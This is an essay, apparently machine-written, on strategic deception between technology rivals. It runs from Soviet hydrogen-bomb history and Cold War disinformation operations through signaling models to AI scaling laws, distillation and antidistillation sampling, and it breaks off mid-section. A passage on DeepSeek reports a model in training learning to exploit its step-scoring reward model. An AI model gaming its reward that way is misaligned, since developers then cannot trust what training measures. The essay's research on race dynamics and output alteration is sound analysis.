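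On 26 February 1950 the Soviet government ordered its scientists to develop both the Super, which they called the Tube, and the Layer Cake. The order came just as the Americans were finding out that the Super didn't work. *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union* (Goncharov, 1997) describes American calculations from the same year that showed the Super would fail, which John von Neumann confirmed by computer at the end of 1950. Fuchs could not pass on the correction because he had left the American laboratory in 1946 and was under arrest by February 1950.

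Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* dates the Soviet decision to drop the Tube to December 1953, with final approval early in 1954. By then theorists at five institutes had contributed to the analysis.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Government backs a hydrogen bomb | 31 January 1950 | 26 February 1950 |
| Scientists conclude that the Super fails | 1950 | December 1953 |
| Scientists find the principle that both countries adopted | January to March 1951 | March to April 1954 |
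| First large test | 1 November 1952, about 10 megatons, not a deliverable bomb | 12 August 1953, about 400 kilotons, deliverable (Layer Cake) |
| First full test of the adopted principle | 1 November 1952 | 22 November 1955 |
| First hydrogen bomb dropped from an aircraft | 21 May 1956 | 6 November 1955 |

The Layer Cake kept the Soviet Union in the race while the Super was failing. It gave the country a usable hydrogen weapon nine months after the first large American test, and it gave Soviet scientists fuel and calculation methods that they could use in the later design. They also had another backup, a powerful atomic bomb that they finished developing in 1953 but never tested. Goncharov concludes that the Layer Cake more than closed the three-year Soviet lag.

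That verdict is generous, because the Soviet Union tested the better design three years after the United States, and the dead end may have been part of the reason. In both countries, physicists found the better principle within months of establishing that the Super would fail. Goncharov himself calls the decision to abandon the Tube the pivotal event that moved effort to the new approach. If Soviet theorists had seen the American calculations in 1950, they might have found the principle sooner.

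But they probably would not have saved the full three years. In 1954 they knew that the Super had failed, and they also learned from a huge American explosion on 1 March that a good design existed. They had already ruled out the Tube and knew the limits of the Layer Cake, so they could work out roughly where to look. Goncharov also argues that neither country could have found the principle until its scientists had learned to model very complicated physics, which took years. The added delay was therefore small, perhaps zero, for a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry, but it may have been a year or more for the most powerful bombs.

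The government had wanted a model of the Layer Cake tested in June 1952, and the test took place fourteen months late. Goncharov does not blame the Super for the delay, but the two projects were competing for some of the country's best physicists.

The Soviets then created their own dead end. After the successful test in August 1953, Sakharov announced a more powerful version of the Layer Cake, and in November the government ordered its development. Theorists soon realised that the idea had little promise, but they had to keep working on it because of the order. The government postponed the test only in July 1955, and it never took place. A second line of research protects a follower only if its managers are willing to close whichever line fails.

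### Operation Shocker

The Americans passed the classical Super to the Soviet Union by accident, but in the 1960s they deliberately gave the Soviets another of their failures as part of an FBI and Army operation called Shocker. The journalist David Wise revealed the operation in his book *Cassidy's Run* (2000) and described it in an interview with C-SPAN.

In 1959 the FBI asked an army sergeant, Joe Cassidy, to play volleyball every Thursday at a YMCA near the White House. A Soviet GRU officer played there too. After six months the officer invited Cassidy to dinner, and the Soviets believed they had found a source themselves. Over 21 years Cassidy gave them 45,000 pages of secret documents, all of which the Joint Chiefs of Staff had approved for release.

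From 1962 to 1969 Cassidy worked at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland, where the United States developed nerve gas. During those years the Joint Chiefs approved a deception in which he gave the Soviets the formula for a deadly nerve agent that American chemists had made but rejected because it was too unstable to keep in a weapon. According to Wise, the aim was to make the Soviets spend time and resources trying to reproduce something they could never use. Publishers Weekly's *Cassidy's Run* says the material as a whole was partly genuine and partly fake.

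By Wise's account, the formula was real and the Americans withheld only what they had learned by trying it, so they did not need to plant a flaw. A leader can turn a failed project into a deception with little extra work, because its scientists have already done the research and know the details well enough to make them convincing.

In its summary of David Wise's *Cassidy's Run* (2000), Penguin Random House claims that the ploy "could have spurred" Moscow to create the world's most powerful nerve gas. This refers to Novichok, a group of nerve agents that the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov helped expose. Wise told C-SPAN that Novichok was ten times more powerful than anything in the American arsenal, but he did not say there that the planted formula had led to it.

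The claim is true only if Soviet chemists learned something from working on the formula that helped them develop Novichok, or if their superiors spent more because they thought the Americans were ahead. Wise offered no evidence of either in the interview. The Army first told him it had no record of the operation, then found the file and refused to release it. Cassidy's main Soviet handler also refused to talk to him. The Soviet Union already had a nerve-gas laboratory in Moscow and three production sites on the Volga, so its chemists would probably have looked for stronger agents anyway. The Kirkus reviewer thought Wise tried to make the story more spectacular than it was.

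The evidence that the deception wasted Soviet effort is no better, and the chemical was a poor choice of dead end. A competent laboratory could discover that it was unstable by making some and storing it. To keep Soviet chemists working after that, the Americans would have needed them to believe that someone at Edgewood had solved the problem. The chemists would then have been trying to turn a deadly but unstable substance into a reliable weapon, which is useful research for a nerve-gas programme even if it fails with that substance.

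The genuine documents may have helped the Soviets more. A Pentagon committee weighed each item, but a reader can learn things from 45,000 pages together that no single page would reveal. The Americans could defend the trade because, besides giving them a chance to mislead chemists, Shocker exposed ten Soviet spies and helped the FBI learn how the GRU communicated with its agents. A deception doesn't have to delay anyone very much if it is part of an operation that is already worthwhile for other reasons.

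### Hints of a secret biological programme

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. According to the New York Review of Books, he did so partly because of a memorandum by the biologist Matthew Meselson, who argued that American research would leak and help other countries copy it. American intelligence then helped spread false stories that the programme was continuing in secret, partly through Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer working for the United States.

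In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), Garthoff asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever" in this deception. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas went further in their history of the Soviet programme. According to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012), they contend that Soviet officials appear to have produced more of an anthrax weapon because they falsely believed the Americans were doing the same. They add that the deception "may have led to" a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax.

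News of a rival's programme can prompt a government to commit to its own. Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) says that the success of the first Soviet atomic bomb inspired the hydrogen bomb programme, but Goncharov's documents suggest that an American announcement was a more direct cause. Soviet leaders had recommendations for organising the work by mid-1949 but put off a decision. On 31 January 1950, President Truman publicly ordered work on a hydrogen bomb to continue. A Soviet committee discussed the matter within four days, and the government approved development within four weeks.

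The biological case is less clear. The Soviet programme was already decades old by 1969, so the deception cannot have started it. Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, says the decision to begin a second, more ambitious generation of the programme was made between 1969 and 1971. False stories about a secret American programme after 1969 could have arrived in time to influence that decision, or just after it was made.

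According to the New York Review of Books, Soviet leaders instead saw the treaty banning biological weapons as a chance to get a monopoly on them. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that they were reacting to a secret American programme, because the Soviet Union could have a monopoly only if the Americans had stopped. Perhaps only some officials believed the stories.

The same article says that the authorities told Soviet scientists the Americans were using the treaty only as a screen. The scientists may therefore have believed in an American programme even without Polyakov's reports, so their recollections can't show that the deception worked. Better evidence would be a Soviet document that cited his reports as a reason to produce more anthrax.

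The narrower claim, that the deception encouraged extra anthrax production, is more believable than the claim that it drove the whole expansion. Even if only the narrower claim is true, the deception backfired. The planners presumably wanted the Soviets to spend money matching a programme that did not exist, and producing more anthrax would have done that. But the anthrax weapon was not a dead end, so the deception could waste Soviet money only by adding to the danger that Nixon had hoped to reduce.

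### How much truth the bait needs

Followers can test a technical claim by building or calculating something, but they can't test a claim about a rival's intentions this way, so a deceiver needs much less truth to support one. The stories about American biological weapons did not have to contain a working method, and no Soviet laboratory could have disproved them. This made them easier to invent than a false blueprint, but it also gave the deceivers less control over how the Soviets responded.

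A false technical document must contain a lot of accurate information, especially if experts will read it. That information may help the follower, if the follower recognises its value. The papers Fuchs handed over in 1948 contained an early version of the idea that later made the hydrogen bomb work. Soviet physicists thought it was too complicated and put it aside, then discovered the principle independently six years later. Someone planting a false document can't rely on readers overlooking such useful material.

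The CIA faced this problem when it tried to mislead Iran in an operation called Merlin. In 2000, a Russian nuclear engineer working for the agency delivered flawed plans for part of a nuclear weapon to Iran's mission in Vienna. The CIA hoped Iranian engineers would lose time on a design that could not work. The operation resembled the Farewell plan, except that the Americans had nothing comparable to Vetrov's papers to show them what technology Iran was seeking.

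The journalist James Risen wrote in *State of War* (2006) that the Russian noticed a flaw almost at once and hinted at it in a letter he left with the plans. If so, the Iranians had the drawings and a warning to check them. Risen argued that the operation might have helped Iran's nuclear programme, since engineers who found the errors could have used the rest of the design.

The government responded to Risen's account in 2015, at the trial of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer accused of giving him the story. Prosecutors and CIA witnesses said the operation had been carefully prepared and denied that it had been reckless or botched. The jury convicted Sterling of leaking secrets, but it did not have to decide whether the plans had fooled anyone. The CIA witnesses were defending their own work, as Weiss was when he wrote about the Farewell operation. Risen's account relied on people who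 thought the Iran operation had gone wrong. Neither side produced a record of what Iranian engineers did with the plans.

Without such a record, the strongest argument against the operation is that Iran was a poor target. A beginner is easier to fool than an experienced weapons laboratory, but it also learns much more from the correct parts of the plans. Iran was closer to a beginner, so the CIA was relying on the flaw staying hidden for years, even if Iran later hired someone who knew more or obtained other plans for comparison.

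## When misleading a rival pays: models and a worked example

If Iranian engineers found the flaw in the CIA's plans, they had good reason to distrust the next foreign plans they received, including sound ones. A follower with a rough idea of how often such signals are false can protect itself by discounting all of them, without having to detect each lie.

### How much to believe a success

Suppose a follower thinks a route has a 30 per cent chance of working, and the leader then shows a successful test. Routes that work produce such a signal 90 per cent of the time. Some dead ends produce it too, through honest mistakes, flattering demonstrations or lies. If q is the share of dead ends that do so, Bayes' rule gives the follower's new belief:

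belief that the route works = (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × q)

If q is 5 per cent, the belief rises to about 89 per cent. Out of 1,000 such routes, 270 would work and produce the signal, and 35 would be dead ends that also produce it. If q is 50 per cent, 350 dead ends would produce it, and the belief rises only to about 44 per cent.

A leader can still fool a rational follower some of the time. Suppose the follower commits to any route that it thinks is more likely than not to work. If the follower knows that q is 20 per cent, a signal raises its belief that the route will work to 66 per cent, so it commits and is wrong about one time in three. It accepts those losses because the signal is still useful. Once q passes about 39 per cent, the belief stays below half even after a signal, and the follower stops acting on signals.

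The leader gains most from a follower whose estimate of q is out of date. A follower that assumes 5 per cent when the true figure is 50 per cent will be 89 per cent confident in a route that has a 44 per cent chance of working. A first deception, or one through a new channel, is therefore likely to work better than one that follows many others.

Each flaw that the follower discovers raises its estimate of q, which hurts the leader when it wants the follower to believe something true, such as when it offers to license a technique or warns that a route is dangerous. Weiss counted this loss of trust as a benefit, but it only helps a leader that doesn't need its rival to believe it. Reilly (2024), in *Misleading Patent Signals*, notes that consumers, inventors and sophisticated investors may read patents differently, so a patent meant to mislead a rival could also mislead the leader's own investors.

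### From a wrong belief to lost months

How much time a follower loses depends on how much effort it diverts and for how long. Suppose it needs W more months of full effort to reach the goal, but puts a share s of its effort into a dead end for T months. During that time it completes (1 − s) × T months' worth of useful work. It then has W − (1 − s) × T months left, so the total time is:

T + W − (1 − s) × T = W + s × T

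The added delay is s × T. A follower that puts 30 per cent of its effort into a dead end for six months loses 1.8 months. If it would have put 10 per cent into the same dead end anyway, the signal diverted only the other 20 per cent, and the added delay is 1.2 months.

Parallel projects lower s. A follower with ten equal teams that assigns one to the false route for six months loses 0.6 months, while a follower with one team loses all six. Early checks lower T. If the follower that diverted 30 per cent finds the error after one month, it loses only 0.3 months.

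Checks take time, and the follower has to run them on true signals as well as false ones. When q is 5 per cent, the route has an 11 per cent chance of being a dead end, and the expected loss is about 0.2 months. A check that takes longer than that isn't worth running, even if it would prevent the whole loss. When q is 50 per cent and the follower still diverts the same effort, the expected loss is about one month, which can justify a check five times as long.

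The formula assumes constant returns, so 30 per cent less effort produces 30 per cent less progress. That is often wrong. If researchers get in each other's way, progress may grow only with the square root of effort. Diverting 30 per cent of the effort then slows progress by about 16 per cent, and the follower loses about one month instead of 1.8. But if only the diverted researchers can do the next necessary step, everyone else has to wait for them and the delay could be the full six months. The follower may also need time to switch back, or it may learn something useful from the dead end, as Sakharov did while checking calculations for the classical Super.

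### When talk costs nothing

The belief update treats q as fixed, but a leader can choose how often to lie, taking the follower's response into account. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a better-informed sender whose message influences a receiver's action, which affects them both. The sender faces no direct penalty for lying, and the two want similar but not identical outcomes. In every equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, the sender reveals at most which of several ranges the truth lies in.

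For example, suppose the leader's progress is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The follower wants to estimate it exactly, but the leader wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the follower's estimate and the one that side wants. The leader can't credibly report 0.6, because a leader at 0.5 would also want to report 0.6. But it can credibly report "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the follower will then estimate the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A leader at 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. Leaders below 0.3 therefore prefer the low report, and leaders above it prefer the high one. If the leader wants the estimate to be too high by 0.25 or more, no report is credible.

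Rivals in a race usually have more sharply opposed interests. If one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, both sides do just as well in equilibrium as if the messages were meaningless, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. *Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) explains that any message that helped the receiver would hurt the sender, who would do better to make it uninformative. These results apply to talk, but less well to prototypes and products, which cost money to fake and can sometimes be tested by a follower.

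### Opponents who reason less far

Building a fake army makes sense only if enemies sometimes heed each other's messages. In 1944 the Allies placed a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest that they would land at Calais. The Germans over-defended Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy.

Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, explains successful deception by assuming that many people reason only a few steps ahead. Some receivers take a message at face value. Some senders expect this and lie, some receivers expect the lie and believe the opposite, and so on. A fully rational sender chooses the message that fools the most common kind of receiver.

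This works only if such opponents are common enough. If most players are fully rational, the outcome is the same as if nobody had sent a message. If few players are fully rational, lying benefits the sender, and even a rational receiver may lose because it prepares for the kind of sender it is most likely to meet.

A sender can also mislead a suspicious rival with the truth. Crawford takes an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, in which a general lights campfires on the road where he is waiting in ambush. His fleeing enemy assumes the fires are a trick, takes that road and runs into him. Beria was similarly suspicious of the true reports about atomic research.

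Experiments support the idea that receivers are too trusting. Crawford describes one by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which one player saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message about it, and another player then chose a number. The receiver did best by matching the true number, while the sender wanted the receiver to choose a number 0, 1 or 2 higher, depending on the version of the game. When the difference was 2, receivers should have ignored every message and chosen 3. But senders revealed some of the truth even as they exaggerated, and receivers believed them more than they should have. The further apart the players' interests were, the less information the messages conveyed, which is what Sobel and Crawford's theory predicts.

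People also often fail to ask why a rival is willing to make them an offer. In a betting experiment by Brocas and colleagues, two players had different private information and each chose whether to bet. In theory neither should have, because an opponent who accepts a bet probably knows something that makes it a bad bet for the other player. Half of the players bet anyway. A follower that gets hold of a rival's secret plans unusually easily may likewise fail to ask why they were so easy to get.

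Crawford adds that people can learn to play the equilibrium if they repeat the same game often enough. The experiments are therefore a better guide to a first deception than to a long campaign.

### Hidden dead ends and misleading patents

A leader can mislead a follower without sending any message, as in Akcigit and Liu's model, where a firm may abandon a sound line of research because it has seen no patent from its rival. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a risky line of research is sound. The line pays 5 if it is and nothing if it isn't, so on average it is worth 3, compared with a certain 2 from a safe line. If the line were sound, there is a 60 per cent chance that the firm's rival would have patented a result by now, but it hasn't. The firm's belief falls to:

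(0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1) = 37.5 per cent

The risky line now seems worth only about 1.9, so the firm switches, even though the line may be sound and the rival just unlucky. The full model also accounts for what the firm has learned from its own work and the possibility that the rival has already switched.

Akcigit and Liu simplify their model by assuming that a firm can't return to a line it has left. Real firms can go back, so the model may exaggerate how long such a mistake lasts.

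Akcigit and Liu propose that a third party collect regular payments from both firms and reward each firm for reporting dead ends promptly. That could work for firms that want profit, but a leader that mainly wants its rivals to stay behind might refuse.

*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* models a race in which firms can also hide their successes. When they have this option, technology may pass to a rival only if one firm solves the first stage soon after the race begins.

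Patents can also mislead rivals, even though they disclose real inventions. Langinier (2005), in *Using Patents to Mislead Rivals*, models an innovator who knows how much her invention can be improved, while her rival does not. She can mislead the rival about this through her decision whether to patent. For example, if firms usually patented only inventions they couldn't improve further, an innovator with a very improvable invention could patent it to make her rival think there was little left to find. Langinier finds that this private knowledge makes disclosure more likely, though it may weaken the incentive to do research.

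What a follower should infer from a patent depends on the market. *On Competition and the Strategic Management of Intellectual Property in Oligopoly* (Jansen, 2010) finds that firms competing over how much to produce tend to patent big innovations and keep small ones secret, possibly because a rival that sees a big cost advantage will produce less. *Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) finds that when legal protection is weak and disclosure helps imitators, firms protect large inventions mainly through secrecy. A missing patent could therefore mean that the leader has found very little or that it has found something too valuable to disclose.

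### When followers copy one another

Followers also watch each other, so a leader may not have to fool all of them. Suppose laboratories decide one after another whether to pursue a route that is equally likely to be sound or a dead end. Each laboratory runs a private test that is right 70 per cent of the time. It also sees what earlier laboratories chose, but not their test results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own test.

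If the first two laboratories pursue the route, the third should join them even if its own test is negative. It can infer that both of their tests were positive, and two positives against its one negative leave it 70 per cent confident that the route is sound. The fourth laboratory learns nothing from the third's choice, so it is in the same position, as is every later one. Economists call this an *information cascade*.

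If the route is a dead end, the chance that the laboratories end up pursuing it together is 0.3² ÷ (0.3² + 0.7²), or about 16 per cent. Adding more laboratories doesn't reduce this chance, because the later ones ignore their own tests. If they all published their test results, the chance would shrink as more reported.

A leader could mislead all the other laboratories by fooling the first two. But a cascade is based on very little evidence, so a good public test can end it, much as published failures soon ended most work on cold fusion. Governments that see only each other's spending don't get this correction. Britain and France's commitment to Concorde may have misled the Soviet Union in this way.

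### What the follower knows about the leader's motives

Sobel and Crawford's result depends on the follower knowing the leader's motives. In the example with the scale from 0 to 1, a follower that wrongly thought the leader wanted it to have an accurate estimate would believe any number the leader reported. The leader could then add 0.1 to the true value and get exactly the estimate it wanted. The result for complete opponents also depends on the follower knowing that the leader is an opponent.

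Joel Sobel dropped this assumption in a 1985 model, which Crawford summarises. In it, friendly senders always tell the truth, and enemies do too until they have an important enough opportunity to lie. If every enemy behaves like this, a long record of small truths doesn't help the follower tell friends from enemies. The genuine documents that Cassidy gave the Soviets may have made the nerve-gas formula more believable, but an enemy would have supplied them as well.

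Firms in Akcigit and Liu's model know that their rivals want profit, and are uncertain only about what those rivals are doing and have found. The belief update depends only on how often dead ends produce success signals, not on motives. The cascade and the s × T formula don't depend on motives either. A follower that records which signals failed can therefore protect itself without deciding whether the leader is careless or dishonest.

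### Exaggerating a lead

A follower that believes a leader's boast may give up or speed up. A model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, helps explain which. Two states race to build a dangerous military technology. Each has a fixed capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. What remains is its performance, and its chance of winning is:

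chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead))

Here *lead* is the state's performance minus its rival's, and m is the *decisiveness* of the race, or how reliably better performance wins. With a lead of 0.2, a state has a 55 per cent chance of winning if m is 1 and an 88 per cent chance if m is 10.

Now suppose m is 5 and the follower can raise its performance by 0.2 with extra effort.

| Where the follower thinks it stands | Chance of winning without extra effort | Chance with extra effort | Gain |
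|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 ahead | 88% | 95% | 7 points |
| 0.2 behind | 27% | 50% | 23 points |
| 0.8 behind | 2% | 5% | 3 points |

If winning is worth 100 more to the follower than losing and the extra effort costs 10, the follower makes the effort only when it thinks it is 0.2 behind. A boast that convinces the follower it is 0.8 behind makes it give up. But a follower that thought it was ahead speeds up if a boast convinces it that it is 0.2 behind. If winning is worth 400 more than losing, the follower makes the effort even when it thinks it is 0.8 behind. A boast may also encourage a follower by suggesting that the goal is reachable.

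The Soviet Union tried to discourage the United States in this way. In October 1957 Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead and could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. But the United States did not back down. It had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four by 1961, and more than 1,000 by 1965.

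Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the boast failed because the Soviets didn't back it up. In their model, a state competes less if it can see that its rival is far ahead, but takes more risks if it knows only that its own capability is low. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the model fixes each state's budget and so can't represent the main American response, building far more missiles. A simpler explanation is that the United States could afford to catch up and thought losing would be intolerable.

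Khrushchev also made the boast in the month the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Sputnik was a real achievement, and it led President Eisenhower to give the delayed American satellite programme higher priority. The United States launched its own satellite within four months.

Even if nobody boasted, a rival may speed up because it overestimates the leader. Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

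Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that revealing both sides' capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, because states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut back on safety. In an example with high enmity, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. A leader that exaggerates its lead in a decisive race therefore takes a risk, because a follower that discovers the gap is small has a strong reason to cut corners.

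Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a follower waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology if the follower is not very capable or the rivalry is only moderate. A capable follower in a bitter rivalry is therefore the most likely to use the technology while still behind, and is also the follower that a leader has most reason to discourage. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same danger from an experiment.

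*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models governments choosing between pausing work on superintelligence and racing with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Certainty of winning may encourage a leader to race, but neither side can count on winning because the technology is uncertain. A leader that makes success look certain could therefore remove one of its rival's reasons to pause, if the rival still thinks it can win.

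*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a race in which the most advanced technology endangers every firm. If the risk is high enough relative to profits, each firm wants to stop, but only if its rivals do too. When firms can't reliably see whether a rival has stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps going and waits for the other to quit. A leader known for exaggerating its progress would find it harder to persuade anyone that it had stopped.

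## Misleading results and altered model outputs in AI

In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published advice on how to train language models, and it contained an important error. OpenAI followed the advice when it built GPT-3, and other developers built large models in similar proportions for about two years before a competitor found the error.

### The scaling laws of 2020

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Training adjusts its *parameters*, the numbers that determine its predictions. The computation needed is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text.

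Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and worked out how the best choice changes as the budget grows:

best model size ∝ compute^0.73

best amount of text ∝ compute^0.27

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text. OpenAI cited the paper to explain why it had trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on comparatively few tokens. DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, trained its 280-billion-parameter model Gopher on a similar amount of text.

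Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), also at DeepMind, then trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that both exponents were close to 0.5, so with ten times the compute, model size and the amount of training text should each grow about 3.2 times. To test this, they trained a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
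|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1 | 20 |
| Score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects | 60% | 67.5% |

Chinchilla was better on most other tests too, and at a quarter of the size it cost much less to run.

The error wasted a lot of compute. According to the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their results, a model with 35 billion parameters and 700 billion training tokens would have predicted text as well as Gopher with less than a third of the compute. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found problems with that fit. Under their corrected formula, the model would have needed about half of Gopher's compute.

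It is much less clear that the error delayed anyone. Models kept improving between 2020 and 2022, and OpenAI had followed its own advice, so the mistake gave it no obvious lead. The paper also correctly signaled that language models improve predictably as developers spend more on training them. Followers probably gained more from knowing that than they lost by making their models too big.

### Why the two laws disagreed

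Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the *learning rate*, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same schedule regardless of the run's length, which could make short runs look worse than necessary.

That explanation turned out to be mostly wrong. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian et al., 2024) reproduced the 2020 result and then removed the disagreement by correcting three other problems. The original analysis had left out the computing cost of the model's last layer. Small models had also spent too much of their training in warm-up, when the learning rate is still rising, and the training settings needed to be adjusted to each model's size. Carefully lowering the learning rate was not essential.

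*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced much of the gap to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They had excluded *embedding* parameters, which turn tokens into numbers the model can process. These are a tiny part of a very large model but a big part of a small one, and most of the 2020 experiments used small models. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study with the same counting method and small model sizes, they got an exponent close to OpenAI's.

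A follower would have struggled to find this error by reading the paper, because the counting method was reasonable and the curves fitted the data well. The error mattered only when developers extended the curves to models far larger than those in the experiments. Checking that took hundreds of training runs, which few laboratories could afford.

The finding that model size and training data should grow about equally has held up as a guide to the cheapest way to train a model to a given quality. Most developers now deliberately train smaller models on more data than this, because smaller models cost less to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 90 times as many per parameter as Chinchilla. Newer models often use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes the old ratio harder to apply. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, was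 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and has 671 billion parameters, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The companies with the most advanced closed models generally don't publish these figures.

### Guessing how o1 worked

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI hid this *reasoning trace* from users and showed them a summary. Its reasons included competitive advantage, the user's experience and a wish to be able to monitor the unedited reasoning.

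OpenAI disclosed part of its method, saying it had trained the model with large-scale *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes successful behaviour more likely. It also published graphs in which accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer. Followers therefore knew that the goal was reachable and roughly which methods to try, but not exactly what OpenAI had rewarded or whether the model searched through alternatives before answering.

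Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter sorted the public guesses in a 2024 lecture called *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*. One popular guess was a *process reward model*, a second model that scores each step of the reasoning, not just the final answer. This was sensible because OpenAI had published a paper on the method, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023), along with 800,000 labels for individual steps. Another guess was *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores many continuations and spends more time on the promising ones. DeepMind had used it to beat the best human players at Go, and researchers at Alibaba built it into an open model called Marco-o1 in November 2024.

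The Chinese company DeepSeek tried both process rewards and tree search, and lists them under "unsuccessful attempts" in *DeepSeek-R1*, its January 2025 paper on a model that roughly matched o1. Its researchers had trouble defining a single step for process rewards and judging whether it was correct, and the model being trained learned to exploit the scoring model. Tree search had worked in games, where a player has a limited number of moves, but a language model has vastly more possible continuations. When the researchers limited the search, it got stuck on mediocre answers, and they couldn't train a good enough model to guide it.

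DeepSeek succeeded with a simpler method, rewarding the model for correct final answers and for following a set format. With this training alone, an experimental version raised its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent. In the paper, DeepSeek cautions that its failures with the other methods don't prove that those methods can't work. OpenAI has never published o1's full training method, so nobody outside the company can say for certain which guesses about o1 were wrong.

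Nothing suggests that OpenAI published its work on process rewards to mislead anyone. The 2023 paper found that scoring individual steps helps to pick the best of many finished solutions, and DeepSeek found the same. Followers had to guess whether the scores would also be good for training. DeepSeek lost little time to its wrong guesses. It previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks after o1-preview and published its method two months later, including failures that a competing firm in Akcigit and Liu's model would have kept secret.

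DeepSeek may have had help from the outputs of American models. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) recount in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that it was accused of training on such outputs, that its own researchers were among those who rebutted the accusations, and that the accusations later resurfaced. In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, said in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns to extract reasoning capabilities for R1 and an earlier model, and that such campaigns shorten development considerably. If they are right, o1 is a poor test of how long a leader's silence can hold back a follower that has no access to the leader's outputs.

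### How antidistillation sampling works

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. A follower can also distil a leader's model without permission, and reasoning traces are especially useful for this because they contain the steps as well as the answer.

A leader can hide the traces, or it can release *altered outputs*, changed so that a student model learns less from them or learns errors. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known way of altering outputs. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability and then draws one at random, so the method can often choose a different word without spoiling the text.

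The defender first needs to know which words would harm a student model. It can't know what model a rival will train, so it uses a small stand-in called the *proxy*. It tests the proxy on the skill it wants to protect, such as solving mathematics problems, and calculates which small change to the proxy's parameters would weaken that skill the most. It then makes a copy of the proxy with that change. It has to do this only once.

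While the teacher is writing, the defender compares how likely each possible next word is under the two versions of the proxy:

harm score = (log probability under the worsened proxy − log probability under the normal proxy) ÷ size of the change

A positive score means that the worsened proxy gives the word a higher probability than the normal one does. Training a student on that word makes the word more likely, which moves the student slightly towards the worsened version. Comparing the two proxies gives approximately the same ranking as training the proxy on each candidate word and retesting it, but only requires running the small proxy twice. Testing each word separately would be impractical because a model has tens of thousands of candidates at every step.

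The teacher then draws its next word using adjusted probabilities:

new probability ∝ exp(log teacher probability ÷ temperature + λ × harm score)

The *temperature* sets how random the choice is, and λ sets how much weight to put on harming the student. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the teacher would otherwise choose "so" 60 per cent of the time and "hence" 40 per cent. If λ times the harm score is −0.5 for "so" and +0.5 for "hence", the probabilities become about 36 and 64 per cent, a change that a reader would hardly notice.

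But the same formula can produce nonsense. If a word has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being chosen and λ times its harm score is 9, its weight rises about 8,000-fold and it can compete with sensible words. The defender sets λ, and raising it does more harm to student models trained on the text but also makes the text worse for readers.

### What it costs the student and the teacher

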